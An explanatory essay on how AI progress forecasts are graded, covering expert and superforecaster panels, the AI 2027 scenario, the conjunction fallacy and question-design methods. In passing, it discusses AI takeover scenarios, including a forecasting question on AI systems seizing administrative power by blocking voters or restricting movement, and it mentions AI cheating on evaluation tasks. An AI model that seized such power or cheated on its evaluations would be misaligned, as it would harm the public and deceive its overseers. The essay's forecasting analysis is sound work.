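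Some entries are hardly more specific than the bare claim, while others describe an event that either happened or didn't:

| Prediction | Due by the end of | Can anyone grade it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Small improvements to LLMs" (large language models) | 2023 | No, it has no measure | |
| Small improvements to DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator | 2023 | No, it has no measure | |
| AI can do "pretty much any task" with a person's guidance | 2024 | No, it has no list of tasks | |
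| GPT-5 "or equivalent" is as big a jump as GPT-4 was | 2024 | Only on an agreed scale | Depends on the scale |
| Google releases a competitor to ChatGPT | 2023 | Only against a named version | True or two months late |
| A new open model is about as good as GPT-3.5 | 2023 | Yes | Probably true |
| Open models are as capable as GPT-4 | 2024 | Yes | True |
| A leading model retrains itself at least daily | 2024 | Yes | False |
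| Language models drive delivery robots | 2025 | Yes | False |
| AI can write complete basic apps | 2025 | Yes | True |

The grade for the entry about Google depends on a detail the entry left out. A reader asked at the time whether "ChatGPT" meant the version that used GPT-3.5 or the one that used GPT-4. Google relaunched its chatbot with its new Gemini model in December 2023, but didn't release the strongest version, Gemini Ultra, until February 2024. The prediction was therefore right if "ChatGPT" meant the GPT-3.5 version, and two months early if it meant the GPT-4 version.

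Even a clear prediction can get the wrong grade. The author marked the prediction about a new open model as false after finding no such release in 2023. But the French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B that December and reported that it matched or beat GPT-3.5 on most benchmarks. Another forecaster predicted that a post written by AI would get at least 30 upvotes on LessWrong in 2022. In *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025), the forecaster graded this "probably D" but admitted to not having looked very hard for such a post.

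After 15 months, the roboticist judged 13 of 22 predictions wholly or mostly right, 6 wholly or mostly wrong, and 3 debatable. Eight of the 22 had been due within three months, and the roboticist admits that most of those were trivial. Excluding the debatable ones, six of the seven short-term predictions were at least mostly right, compared with seven of the twelve for 2024. The 2024 rate, 58%, is within the stated range of 40% to 70%.

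Another review a year later found that the author had been about right on software and too optimistic about robots. That is useful to a roboticist choosing a project, and nobody could have learned it by checking only whether AI had improved. But the grades cover only what the author thought to predict. The biggest omission by far was reasoning models, which became the dominant kind of model about a year after the author wrote the list.

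### Panels of experts

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI and climate, and others were superforecasters, who have outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* grades the 38 questions, out of 172, whose outcomes are known. On four AI questions, both groups had thought the actual outcome unlikely:

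| Outcome | Chance according to experts | Chance according to superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters may well have been nearly certain that AI would get better at maths, so they would have learned almost nothing from seeing it happen. But they gave the gold medal a probability of only 2.3%, so that result carried 5.4 bits of information.

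The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. So their mistakes about AI don't show that they underestimate technology in general. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no evidence that it was more accurate than extending the trend.

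People's accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. The grades therefore didn't help to show whose long-term views to trust, which the institute had also hoped they would do.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel about AI. In late 2025, it asked about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a benchmark of very difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

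This is good evidence, but weaker than it looks. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while a score of 14% would have meant about two. A model that solves 14% of such problems in the long run would solve at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time, and several models took the test, which makes it more likely that one of them would do so by luck. The problems also change over time, and later scores may be lower. The institute will still count at least 33% as the result, because the question is about the best score, which can't fall. A forecast of a typical good model's score would therefore have been too low.

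In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would have on METR's tasks by the end of the year. The record was about 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That was already above the public's median and close to the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

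The median forecasts from experts and superforecasters almost exactly matched METR's older trend, whether or not the forecasters used it. On that trend, the record of 1.5 hours would have doubled every seven months and reached about 3.4 hours by the end of December. Doubling every four months would have brought it to 6.4 hours. The forecasters could have been right that AI would improve exponentially and still have been wrong about the rate.

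### AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain that uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. In 2027 the systems take over the company's programming, and by the end of the year the company has superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. The authors also predicted many interim figures, such as benchmark scores, revenue and computing power.

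In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It compared how fast each quantity was changing with the pace in the scenario, so 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the project published the scenario, in which the leading company reaches $500 billion about two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI took about six months to reach that valuation, in October, so its valuation grew at about a third of the predicted pace.

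To get a single figure, the authors grouped the predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. They summarised this as roughly 65%. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less informative than measures of what AI can do. That reason is sensible, but the choice affects the result a lot. If all seven computing predictions were on schedule and the other eight were moving at half the predicted pace, the average across predictions would be 73%, but the average across five categories, with computing as one of them, would be 60%.

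At 65% of the predicted pace, the progress expected in the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 would take about 32 months, and the progress expected in the 33 months to the end of 2027 would take about 51. The scenario's last year would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors moved that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

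AI 2027's clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix problems in real software. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. It also put OpenBrain, its fictional leading company, three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while its authors now estimate that the real leader is no more than two months ahead. Its revenue forecast was closer, at $18 billion a year for the leading company compared with about $20 billion for OpenAI. It was also broadly right that AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice.

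Other forecasters were also wrong about 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey whose respondents predicted a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year. The actual top score was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. Ajeya Cotra, who took the same survey, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. The institute's panels had underestimated benchmark scores, so forecasters don't always err in the same direction.

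#### Grading oneself

Kokotajlo and his colleagues explain their grades in unusual detail and publish the spreadsheet behind them, but an outsider might have made some of their grading choices differently. The graph of METR's time horizon that they first shared contained an error. The real horizon grew at 66% of the pace shown in that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a central run of their model, which the graph should have shown. The 104% figure is the better test of their model, but readers in April 2025 saw the erroneous graph, so 66% is the right figure for judging the published forecast.

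The AI Futures Project also had to grade a prediction about how much AI speeds up AI research, although nobody had measured the starting point well. After publishing the scenario, they learned of a METR experiment in which programmers took longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them. They told a reader that they now think AI helped less in early 2025 than they had assumed, and that only by late 2025 did it help about as much as their original estimate for early 2025. Measured against the scenario's schedule, the speedup had therefore made almost no progress, even though they believe it had grown.

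*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) graded the scenario again in August 2026 and put the pace at 70% to 90%, or about 75%. It left out some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been among the worst misses. The two grades therefore don't show whether AI caught up with the scenario, or by how much.

By then the largest error was about how much attention the public pays to AI. AI seems much more prominent to the authors than it did a year earlier, but their chosen survey shows no change, and they wonder whether they should have chosen a better one. They may be right, but a forecaster who changes the measure after seeing the result could make almost any prediction look correct. They also think they were wrong to predict that China's government would by then have merged the country's AI projects and made computing power a high priority.

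### When dates move later

During 2025, the AI Futures Project pushed back its forecasts of when AI will reach the main milestones, although AI improved throughout the year. It then moved them earlier. It reports that in the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028. He means an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

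Metaculus's median date for "weakly general AI", whose criteria include playing an Atari game, has also moved later. It moved from April 2027 to November 2027, and by July 2026 it was August 2028. These later dates could be mistaken for a sign that AI had got worse.

A forecaster's median date for an event can move later without her changing her mind. Suppose she thinks the event has a 2.8% chance of happening in any given month, which gives it about a 50% chance of happening within two years. If a year passes without the event, she still thinks it has about a 50% chance of happening within the next two years, so her median date is now a year later.

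Forecasters can also move a date later because AI improved less than they had expected. A forecaster who expects a model to gain 25 points a year on a test will predict that it takes two years to go from 40% to 90%. If the score rises by only 10 points in the first year, she may expect it to take another four, which moves her date back three years even though the model improved.

### When wording moves dates

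Small changes to a question can move the answers by decades. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research project, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave this a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others about the full automation of labour, the point when people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave that a 50% chance only by 2116.

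The dates researchers gave for machines doing every task and machines doing every job are 69 years apart, even though an occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The researchers asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have reminded them of practical obstacles. Whatever the reason, at least one of the dates must be a poor summary of what researchers believed.

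AI Impacts had asked the same questions in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The medians were then 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, so within a year they moved earlier by 13 and 48 years. But the gap between the two wordings, 104 years in the first survey and 69 in the second, was larger than either shift.

The survey is now too old to show what researchers expect in 2026. More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a commercially available system that can outperform a very good professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median year is 2050.

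The 2050 date assumes that the panel will agree before 2100, so "Experts expect AGI by 2050" would be a misleading summary. If a single expert held both median views, the chance by 2050 would be half of 80%, or 40%. The date also depends on how quickly the panel would agree. An expert who expects such a system in 2045 might give a later date because she thinks her colleagues will argue about it for years. Metaculus's date of 2028 is 22 years earlier, but the two groups may not disagree, because Metaculus requires much less of its "weakly general" system.

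### Sceptics' forecasts

Some sceptics' predictions are as vague as the claim that AI will improve. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the programmer Dan Luu reviews the predictions of Zitron, one of the most widely cited sceptics. Luu had earlier graded the predictions of famous futurists and found most of them wrong too.

Zitron's clearest failed forecast was about Gemini. Google had forecast 500 million users by the end of 2025, and Zitron called the number so unrealistic that Google should have fired its chief executive. According to Luu, Gemini reached 750 million. Zitron also thought the programming tool Cursor had no realistic buyer, but its makers later sold it for $60 billion.

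Other predictions are harder to grade. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. These figures are strong evidence against Zitron's argument that the big technology companies turned to AI because they no longer knew how to grow. But "dying" has no deadline, and as Luu admits, someone could still say that Meta hasn't died yet.

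Luu thinks Zitron's language implies near certainty, and puts the implied confidence of some of his failed predictions at 99.9999% or more. Zitron didn't state those figures, and people mean very different things by strong words, as Sherman Kent found at the CIA. But if Zitron meant even 95%, he should rarely have been wrong.

Luu left out predictions that were almost certain to come true. For example, Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse within one to two years or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. A Reddit user had mistakenly counted this prediction as wrong. Luu didn't count it as correct either, because a company that spends more than it earns has few other options.

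Including near-certain predictions can make a bad record look good. Suppose someone makes five predictions that people care about, each at 99%, and all five are wrong. They then add 95 near-certainties at 99.99%, which all come true. Their average Brier score is about 0.05, much better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

Zitron later wrote that he had realised it "isn't super useful to attach things to time". Luu finds that Zitron has made fewer dated predictions since. This protects him from another mistake like the one about Gemini, but makes it harder for readers to tell what he expects.

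Gary Marcus did better when he predicted, around the start of 2025, that AGI would not arrive that year. Elon Musk had suggested that it might. Marcus was right by almost any standard, and the institute's panel still placed AGI decades away in 2026. His prediction was useful to anyone who believed Musk, but most informed people would already have thought it very likely.

Marcus also predicted that AI agents would be hyped heavily in 2025 but remain far from reliable, except perhaps in very narrow uses. This prediction was riskier, since companies were promising useful agents that year. It was mostly right, though programming agents became a bigger exception than "very narrow" suggests. Kokotajlo and his co-authors predicted nearly the same thing for 2025 in a scenario that ends in superintelligence, so the unreliability of agents that year was little reason to prefer Marcus's view of AI to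 theirs.

The statistician Nate Silver predicted in 2025 that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably matched the best human forecasters on the institute's own benchmark. If so, Cowen was right and Silver overestimated the time needed by about a decade.

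The result is not yet secure. For one leading system, the institute calculated that a gap as large as the measured one would appear about 41% of the time if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. That fits equal skill or a small difference that the test couldn't detect. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the institute compares new AI systems with human forecasts from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable, and the institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026. In a separate Metaculus tournament in early 2026, professional forecasters were still narrowly ahead of the bots.

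Another skeptical forecast can be checked soon. Anthropic expected "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research put the chance of that at about 6%. If it doesn't arrive by then, Redwood's forecast will have been closer than a forecast of 50%, but a single outcome can't show whether 6% was a better estimate than 2% or 15%.

### Which forecasts get graded

People are more likely to look up an old forecast if its author has become known for being right. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario for the following five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gives its success as one reason to take the later scenario, *AI 2027*, seriously, but also lists misses, such as a predicted rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 of the 2021 scenario's predictions. The yearly results add up to 19 right, 9 ambiguous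 or partly right and 7 wrong. The share that was completely right fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024.

That is an impressive record for such detailed predictions. But if 200 people had written scenarios in 2021, each with a 2% chance of doing this well by luck, about four would have succeeded, and readers would probably now be discussing one of them. *AI 2027* is a fairer test of Kokotajlo's skill because it was famous before anyone could check its predictions.

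Checking forecasts early can also make a forecaster look too cautious. A forecast that AI will reach some level by the end of the year can come true in March, but it can't fail until the deadline. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes ten such forecasts at 50% each, so about five will come true. If two have come true by June, every forecast settled so far has come true, and the forecaster seems to have been too cautious. This affects the panel's forecasts of time horizons and programming scores, where the surprise came early. Those surprises are still real, but a fair grade also has to include the questions on which progress was slower than the panel expected, and those take longer to settle.

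In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra scored her ten forecasts for 2026 on 13 August, more than four months before their deadline. She had given five easier tasks about an 80% chance each. By her account, AI had clearly done two of them, beating a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably done a third, making a simple visual novel. It was unclear whether AI could plan a child's birthday party, and it had not yet made a coherent four-minute video. She had given five harder tasks about a 20% chance each. AI had arguably done one of these, producing mathematics good enough for a top journal, but was nowhere near organising a wedding.

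Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. But she noted that she had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks tend to be easier for AI. For example, an Olympiad problem has a clear statement and a correct answer, unlike much of the work of planning a wedding, such as dealing with an unresponsive caterer. If people mostly forecast things that are easy to grade, the results will probably make AI look more capable than it is in ordinary work.

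Forecasters can reduce these problems by publishing a fixed number of forecasts every year and grading all of them. The State of AI Report does this, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses among 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025. Its hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial successes. Whether that is good depends on how hard the predictions were. A 48% hit rate would be poor for predictions like "small improvements to LLMs", but excellent for events that everyone else had given a 10% chance.

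## What is lost when a forecast becomes more specific?

The State of AI Report could probably have beaten its 48% hit rate by leaving out details. A forecast that names a company has to be right about both the trend and the company, and the report lists picking the right trend but the wrong protagonist among the reasons for its misses. Its clearest example is a forecast about Apple and on-device AI, which runs on the phone or laptop itself.

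A condition that a forecaster adds can lower the probability of the whole forecast or leave it unchanged, but can never raise it. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this the conjunction rule:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

The rule holds because every future in which A and B both happen is also a future in which A happens.

Suppose someone forecasts that by the end of 2027 an AI system will be able to do a small firm's accounts without mistakes, that an American company will make it, that anyone will be able to buy it, that it will cost under $500 a year, and that the tax authorities will accept its work. The forecaster gives each of these a 90% chance. The chance that all five come true depends on how they are related:

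| Relation between the five conditions | Chance that all come true |
|---|---|
| No two ever fail together | 50% |
| Independent (one has no bearing on the others) | 59% |
| All come true or all fail | 90% |

The 59% is 0.9 to the fifth power. The real figure is probably somewhat higher, because a system good enough to do the accounts is also more likely to win over the tax authorities. But a forecaster who feels 90% sure of each part shouldn't feel 90% sure of the whole without a reason to think the parts will tend to come true or fail together. DeBoer's 17 conditions put him at a disadvantage for the same reason.

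But a more specific forecast is more informative if it comes true. If the five conditions are independent, learning that all of them came true gives a listener 0.76 bits of information, compared with 0.15 bits for one of them.

Some added details clarify which event is being forecast rather than add conditions to it. For example, a forecaster might specify that cheating on METR's tasks counts as failure. That rule gives a lower probability than counting cheating as success would, but the original forecast had no definite probability because it didn't specify how to count cheating.

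### Why detailed stories seem likely

People often judge a detailed story more probable than a simpler one that it contains. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known experiment, people read about Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations as a student. They then judged whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Futility Closet's *The Linda Problem* (2011) reports that 85% chose the second option, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

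Some respondents may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist, which would make their answer reasonable. Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments is harder to explain away. They described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and asked people to bet on a sequence of colours appearing in 20 rolls. Most preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to red-green-red-red-red, probably because it has a larger share of green. But the longer sequence is the shorter one with a green in front, so it can never appear without the shorter one. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that nobody had to interpret the word "probability" here, since the aim was to win $25.

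Professional forecasters made a similar mistake. At a forecasting congress in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman divided 115 analysts into two groups. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The second group gave the higher probability on average. Everyday Statistics' *The Conjunction Fallacy* concludes that a story becomes less probable but feels more convincing as it becomes more complete.

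No analyst saw both statements, so none contradicted themselves. Reading about an invasion may also have made one group think of a way for relations to break down that the other group hadn't considered. In that case, the longer statement was useful because it showed that the estimate for the shorter one was too low.

Suppose a reader of AI scenarios gives a 10% chance that American employers will cut a quarter of programming jobs by 2030. She then reads a story in which AI agents learn to maintain large programs and employers make those cuts, and she thinks it is 20% likely. She can't keep both estimates, because the story includes the cuts and so can't be more likely than the cuts alone. If she had overlooked the route it describes, she should raise her estimate for the cuts to at least 20%. If it seemed likely only because it was well written, she should lower her estimate for the story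 to 10% or less.

### *AI 2027* as a story and as a forecast

Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, argues that the scenario Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in 2025 relies on narrative technique, not forecasting. He compares its appeal to the Linda problem. He finds it masterful at making one nightmare vivid but thinks it barely explains how each AI system leads to the next. One system improves day by day on data produced by copies of itself, and another depends on breakthroughs that the story doesn't explain. Marcus says that where a reader might ask how a system works, the story moves to what the president hears in a briefing.

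Marcus also wanted a probability for each of the scenario's unlikely steps. He offers a calculation of his own, with eight steps that each have a 5% chance and are independent "for simplicity":

0.05⁸ ≈ 0.00000000004

He concludes that the scenario's darker ending, in which bioengineered human-like creatures replace people, has a chance "indistinguishable from zero" of happening within a decade.

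The calculation gives such a low probability mainly because it assumes the steps are independent. In the scenario, earlier steps make later ones more likely, since an AI that is great at research would make the next invention easier. If the first step has a 5% chance and each of the other seven has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has a chance of about 0.4%, roughly a hundred million times Marcus's figure. He also dismisses the outcome because one route to it is improbable, though AI might get there by another route or ten years later. Still, 0.4% is small, and Marcus is right that readers shouldn't expect events to follow the story closely.

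AI 2027 presents its scenario as a best guess about what the arrival of superhuman AI might look like, and doesn't claim that the events will all happen as described. A best guess can be very unlikely. In an eight-horse race, the most probable finishing order may have less than a 1% chance, but someone who has to name one order should still name that one. AI 2027 compares the scenario to military war games. It says that writing out the whole picture brought up questions and connections its writers would otherwise have missed, and that concrete predictions let people check years later who was right.

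For these purposes, grading a scenario's parts makes more sense than grading it as a whole. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch studied the authors' models before publication and expected superhuman programming systems to take longer. The scenario seemed far-fetched to them, but a year later they found many of its specific predictions "scarily close" to reality. Events are running somewhat behind its schedule, according to the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*. If every event in a scenario happens a few months late, the scenario is false as a whole, but someone who prepared for it would still be better prepared than someone who had heard only that AI would improve.

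A detailed scenario can still show readers the odds if it includes the probability of each step given the ones before it. *AI 2027* did some of this in an appendix on when AI would surpass the best programmers. By Marcus's reading, only one of the three forecasts there gave at least a 50% chance of that happening by 2027. The main story follows the faster timeline, so a reader who skipped the appendix could easily have missed how uncertain the date was.

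### Why audiences prefer narrow ranges

Forecasters also have a social reason to be more specific than their knowledge allows. *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) describes an experiment in which people compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, one of 140 to 150 and the other of 50 to 300. After being told the correct answer was 159, about 90% said 140 to 150 was the better estimate, although only the wider range contained the answer.

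Yaniv and Foster explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. They measure inaccuracy by comparing the error with the precision that the estimate claims:

normalised error = (correct answer − middle of the range) ÷ width of the range

| Estimate | Middle | Width | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 to 150 | 145 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 50 to 300 | 175 | 250 | −0.06 |
| 130 to 132 | 131 | 2 | 14 |

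In their model, people like an estimate less as its range gets wider and as its normalised error (the size of the error relative to the width of the range) grows. People will therefore choose a narrow wrong range over a wide correct one when the narrow one misses by little relative to its width and the wide one is nearly useless. The range from 130 to 132 should be much less popular, because it is very narrow and is 14 times its own width away from the truth.

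In an earlier study, *Judgement, Graininess and Categories*, Yaniv and Foster (1990) asked people to imagine that they were senators with two aides. The aides were asked how much the federal government spent on education. One said $20 to $40 billion, the other said $18 to $20 billion, and the correct answer was $22.5 billion. For many such pairs, participants picked the aide they would rather consult again, and the trade-off model predicted their choices. Yaniv and Foster also give the example of a forecast that inflation next year will be between 1% and 55%, which is almost certain to be right but seems vacuous.

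People who produce estimates seem to share these preferences. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, asked 43 people for ranges that they were 95% sure contained the answers to 42 general-knowledge questions. The ranges contained the answer only 43% of the time. To reach 95%, the median participant would have had to make every range 17 times as wide. If someone guessed that the United States had 200 to 260 million people, the widened range would run from below zero to 740 million. Yaniv and Foster suggest reading such ranges as signs of how large an error to expect. In their data, the typical error about equaled the width of the range.

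They add that a forecaster gets credit for being informative immediately but is penalized for being wrong only later, if at all, and for AI forecasts the wait can be years. A commentator who says that AI will replace half of all lawyers by 2029 sounds more knowledgeable today than one who says it will replace between 2% and 60%.

People's preference for a narrow forecast can reverse once they know the outcome, depending on what they are asked. Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, told 250 people about two geologists who predicted how far lava would flow. One said 25 to 35 km and the other 5 to 55 km. Before hearing the outcome, 88% thought the geologist with the narrow range conveyed more certainty, and 87% thought he used the more advanced models. Some participants then learned that the lava had flowed 45 km. On a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct),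 they rated the narrow forecast 3.2 and the wide one 5.3.

The narrow lava forecast had a normalised error of 1.5, almost the same as the estimate of 140 to 150 UN members. The two results therefore probably differ because the experimenters asked different questions. Yaniv and Foster asked which estimate was better, while Teigen and colleagues asked how correct each one was, and people can prefer a forecast they consider wrong.

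In another experiment, Teigen and colleagues gave probabilities with the ranges. One geologist was 50% sure that a flood would extend 4 to 7 km, and the other was 90% sure that it would extend 2 to 9 km. Both could have held the same view. When the water reached 8 km, participants rated the narrow forecast much less correct, at 3.9 against 5.9, although a 50% range should miss half the time. Forecasters who publish a range for AI progress should therefore expect many readers to ignore the probability and judge the forecast by whether the outcome falls inside the range. Publishing a 50% range and a 90% range together can reduce this problem.

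### Rigour and relevance

A more specific forecast can also be less relevant to what people wanted to know. A parent may wonder whether her son should train as a translator. That question is hard to settle, so a forecaster might instead ask whether an AI will exceed some score on a translation benchmark by December 2027. Whoever judges the forecast can look up the answer, but it may hardly affect the parent's decision.

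Forecasting surveys often include questions about both benchmarks and real-world effects. In a survey about 2025 that Epoch AI analysed, about half the questions covered benchmarks related to AI research, and the other half covered effects such as cyberattacks, revenue and public opinion. This is a reasonable compromise, but the benchmark questions will usually produce the clearest grades, so readers may give them too much weight.

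A measure can also stop tracking its subject once developers aim at it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, on LMArena, a leaderboard on which users compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the one they prefer. It came second, but the downloadable version later ranked far lower. A forecast of Meta's position on the leaderboard would therefore have been tested against a model that the public couldn't get.

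The forecaster can require the judge to test the publicly available model on tasks written after its release. This protects the measure for a while, but it doesn't show that the measure was worth forecasting.

### Choosing questions by what they would change

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find questions that are both rigorous and relevant. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) started with a large question that nobody can settle soon and looked for earlier events that would change people's answers to it. Their "ultimate question" was whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

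Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each interviewee gave a probability for the ultimate question, then named events that would considerably change that probability and had at least a 10% chance of happening. The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with exact resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and what probability they would give for the ultimate question if the event happened and if it didn't.

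In this method, a good question has a possible answer that would change the larger belief a lot and that the forecaster thinks has a real chance of occurring. One question is whether AI systems will take over administrative power by 2030. The answer is yes if any one of five conditions is met, such as AI systems preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or restricting the movement of more than 3% of residents for at least three months. Each condition joined with "or" makes a yes more likely, whereas joining them with "and" would make it less likely, so the question can be very detailed without being nearly impossible to satisfy.

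To see how one branch works, take a forecaster who gives the ultimate question a 5% chance and the takeover of administrative power a 20% chance. (These figures are invented.) If it happens, she would raise the 5% to 13%, and if it doesn't, she would lower it to 3%. Her figures are consistent, since 0.2 × 13 + 0.8 × 3 = 5. Before she knows the answer, she should expect it to move her belief by

0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2 percentage points

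The same sum gives much less for two other kinds of question:

| Question | Chance of yes | Belief after yes | Belief after no | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of administrative power | 20% | 13% | 3% | 3.2 points |
| A popular benchmark threshold | 50% | 5.5% | 4.5% | 0.5 points |
| An extremely unlikely disaster | 0.1% | 50% | 4.95% | 0.09 points |

The disaster would change her mind the most if it happened, but she almost certainly won't learn anything from asking about it.

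McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten popular AI questions from two forecasting sites, including one about a famous bet on whether a machine will pass a Turing test. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular ones. Among questions due by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. The question about administrative power would remove about 3.6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty, compared with under 0.3% for every popular question.

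These results depend on eight people who spent at most a minute on each question. The superforecasters also had to predict how their own minds would change, and nobody can check those predictions until the events happen or the deadlines pass. Writing 75 questions after more than 20 interviews took a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend a shorter version for most uses. The idea behind the method seems sound even if the ninefold figure turns out to be wrong.

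Which questions are most informative also depends on who is asking. Experts, most of whom were very worried about AI, valued questions about advanced abilities and about whether AI systems share human aims. The more sceptical superforecasters put more weight on concrete harms. A forecast can therefore decide the matter for one side but hardly affect the other's view. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone make this comparison by forecasting the ultimate question alongside four of the most informative earlier ones.

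Planners can also use this method to learn from stories such as *AI 2027* without having to believe any single scenario in full. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* recommends an approach from Tetlock and Peter Scoblic, in which planners write several scenarios and then ask clusters of short-term questions whose answers give early signs of which one is coming.

### Uncertain or vague

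Some people avoid specific forecasts because they don't know what will happen. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, argues that everyone should have wide margins of error about language models. He would not be surprised if, within three to five years, they could do most economically useful mental work better than human experts, or if the best models of 2030 were better only in "normal" ways, with lower costs and steady gains, though he expects something in between.

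Carlini reasons that no known physical law limits language models the way physics limits how high a hot-air balloon can rise, and that models keep passing the limits people announce. He used to believe in such limits himself. But fast progress can stop. Someone in the 1960s who extended the trend from the first satellites to the moon landings might have expected people on Mars soon afterwards. Instead, the share of government spending on space fell by half and never recovered. Much of the progress in language models has likewise come from spending more, and investors could lose patience.

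This argument justifies uncertainty, but not vagueness. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance that METR's longest 80% time horizon will be between 5 and 400 hours at the end of 2027 is very uncertain, but a result of 3 hours or 500 hours would count against her. A forecaster who says the horizon will be "dramatically longer" hasn't ruled out any particular figure.

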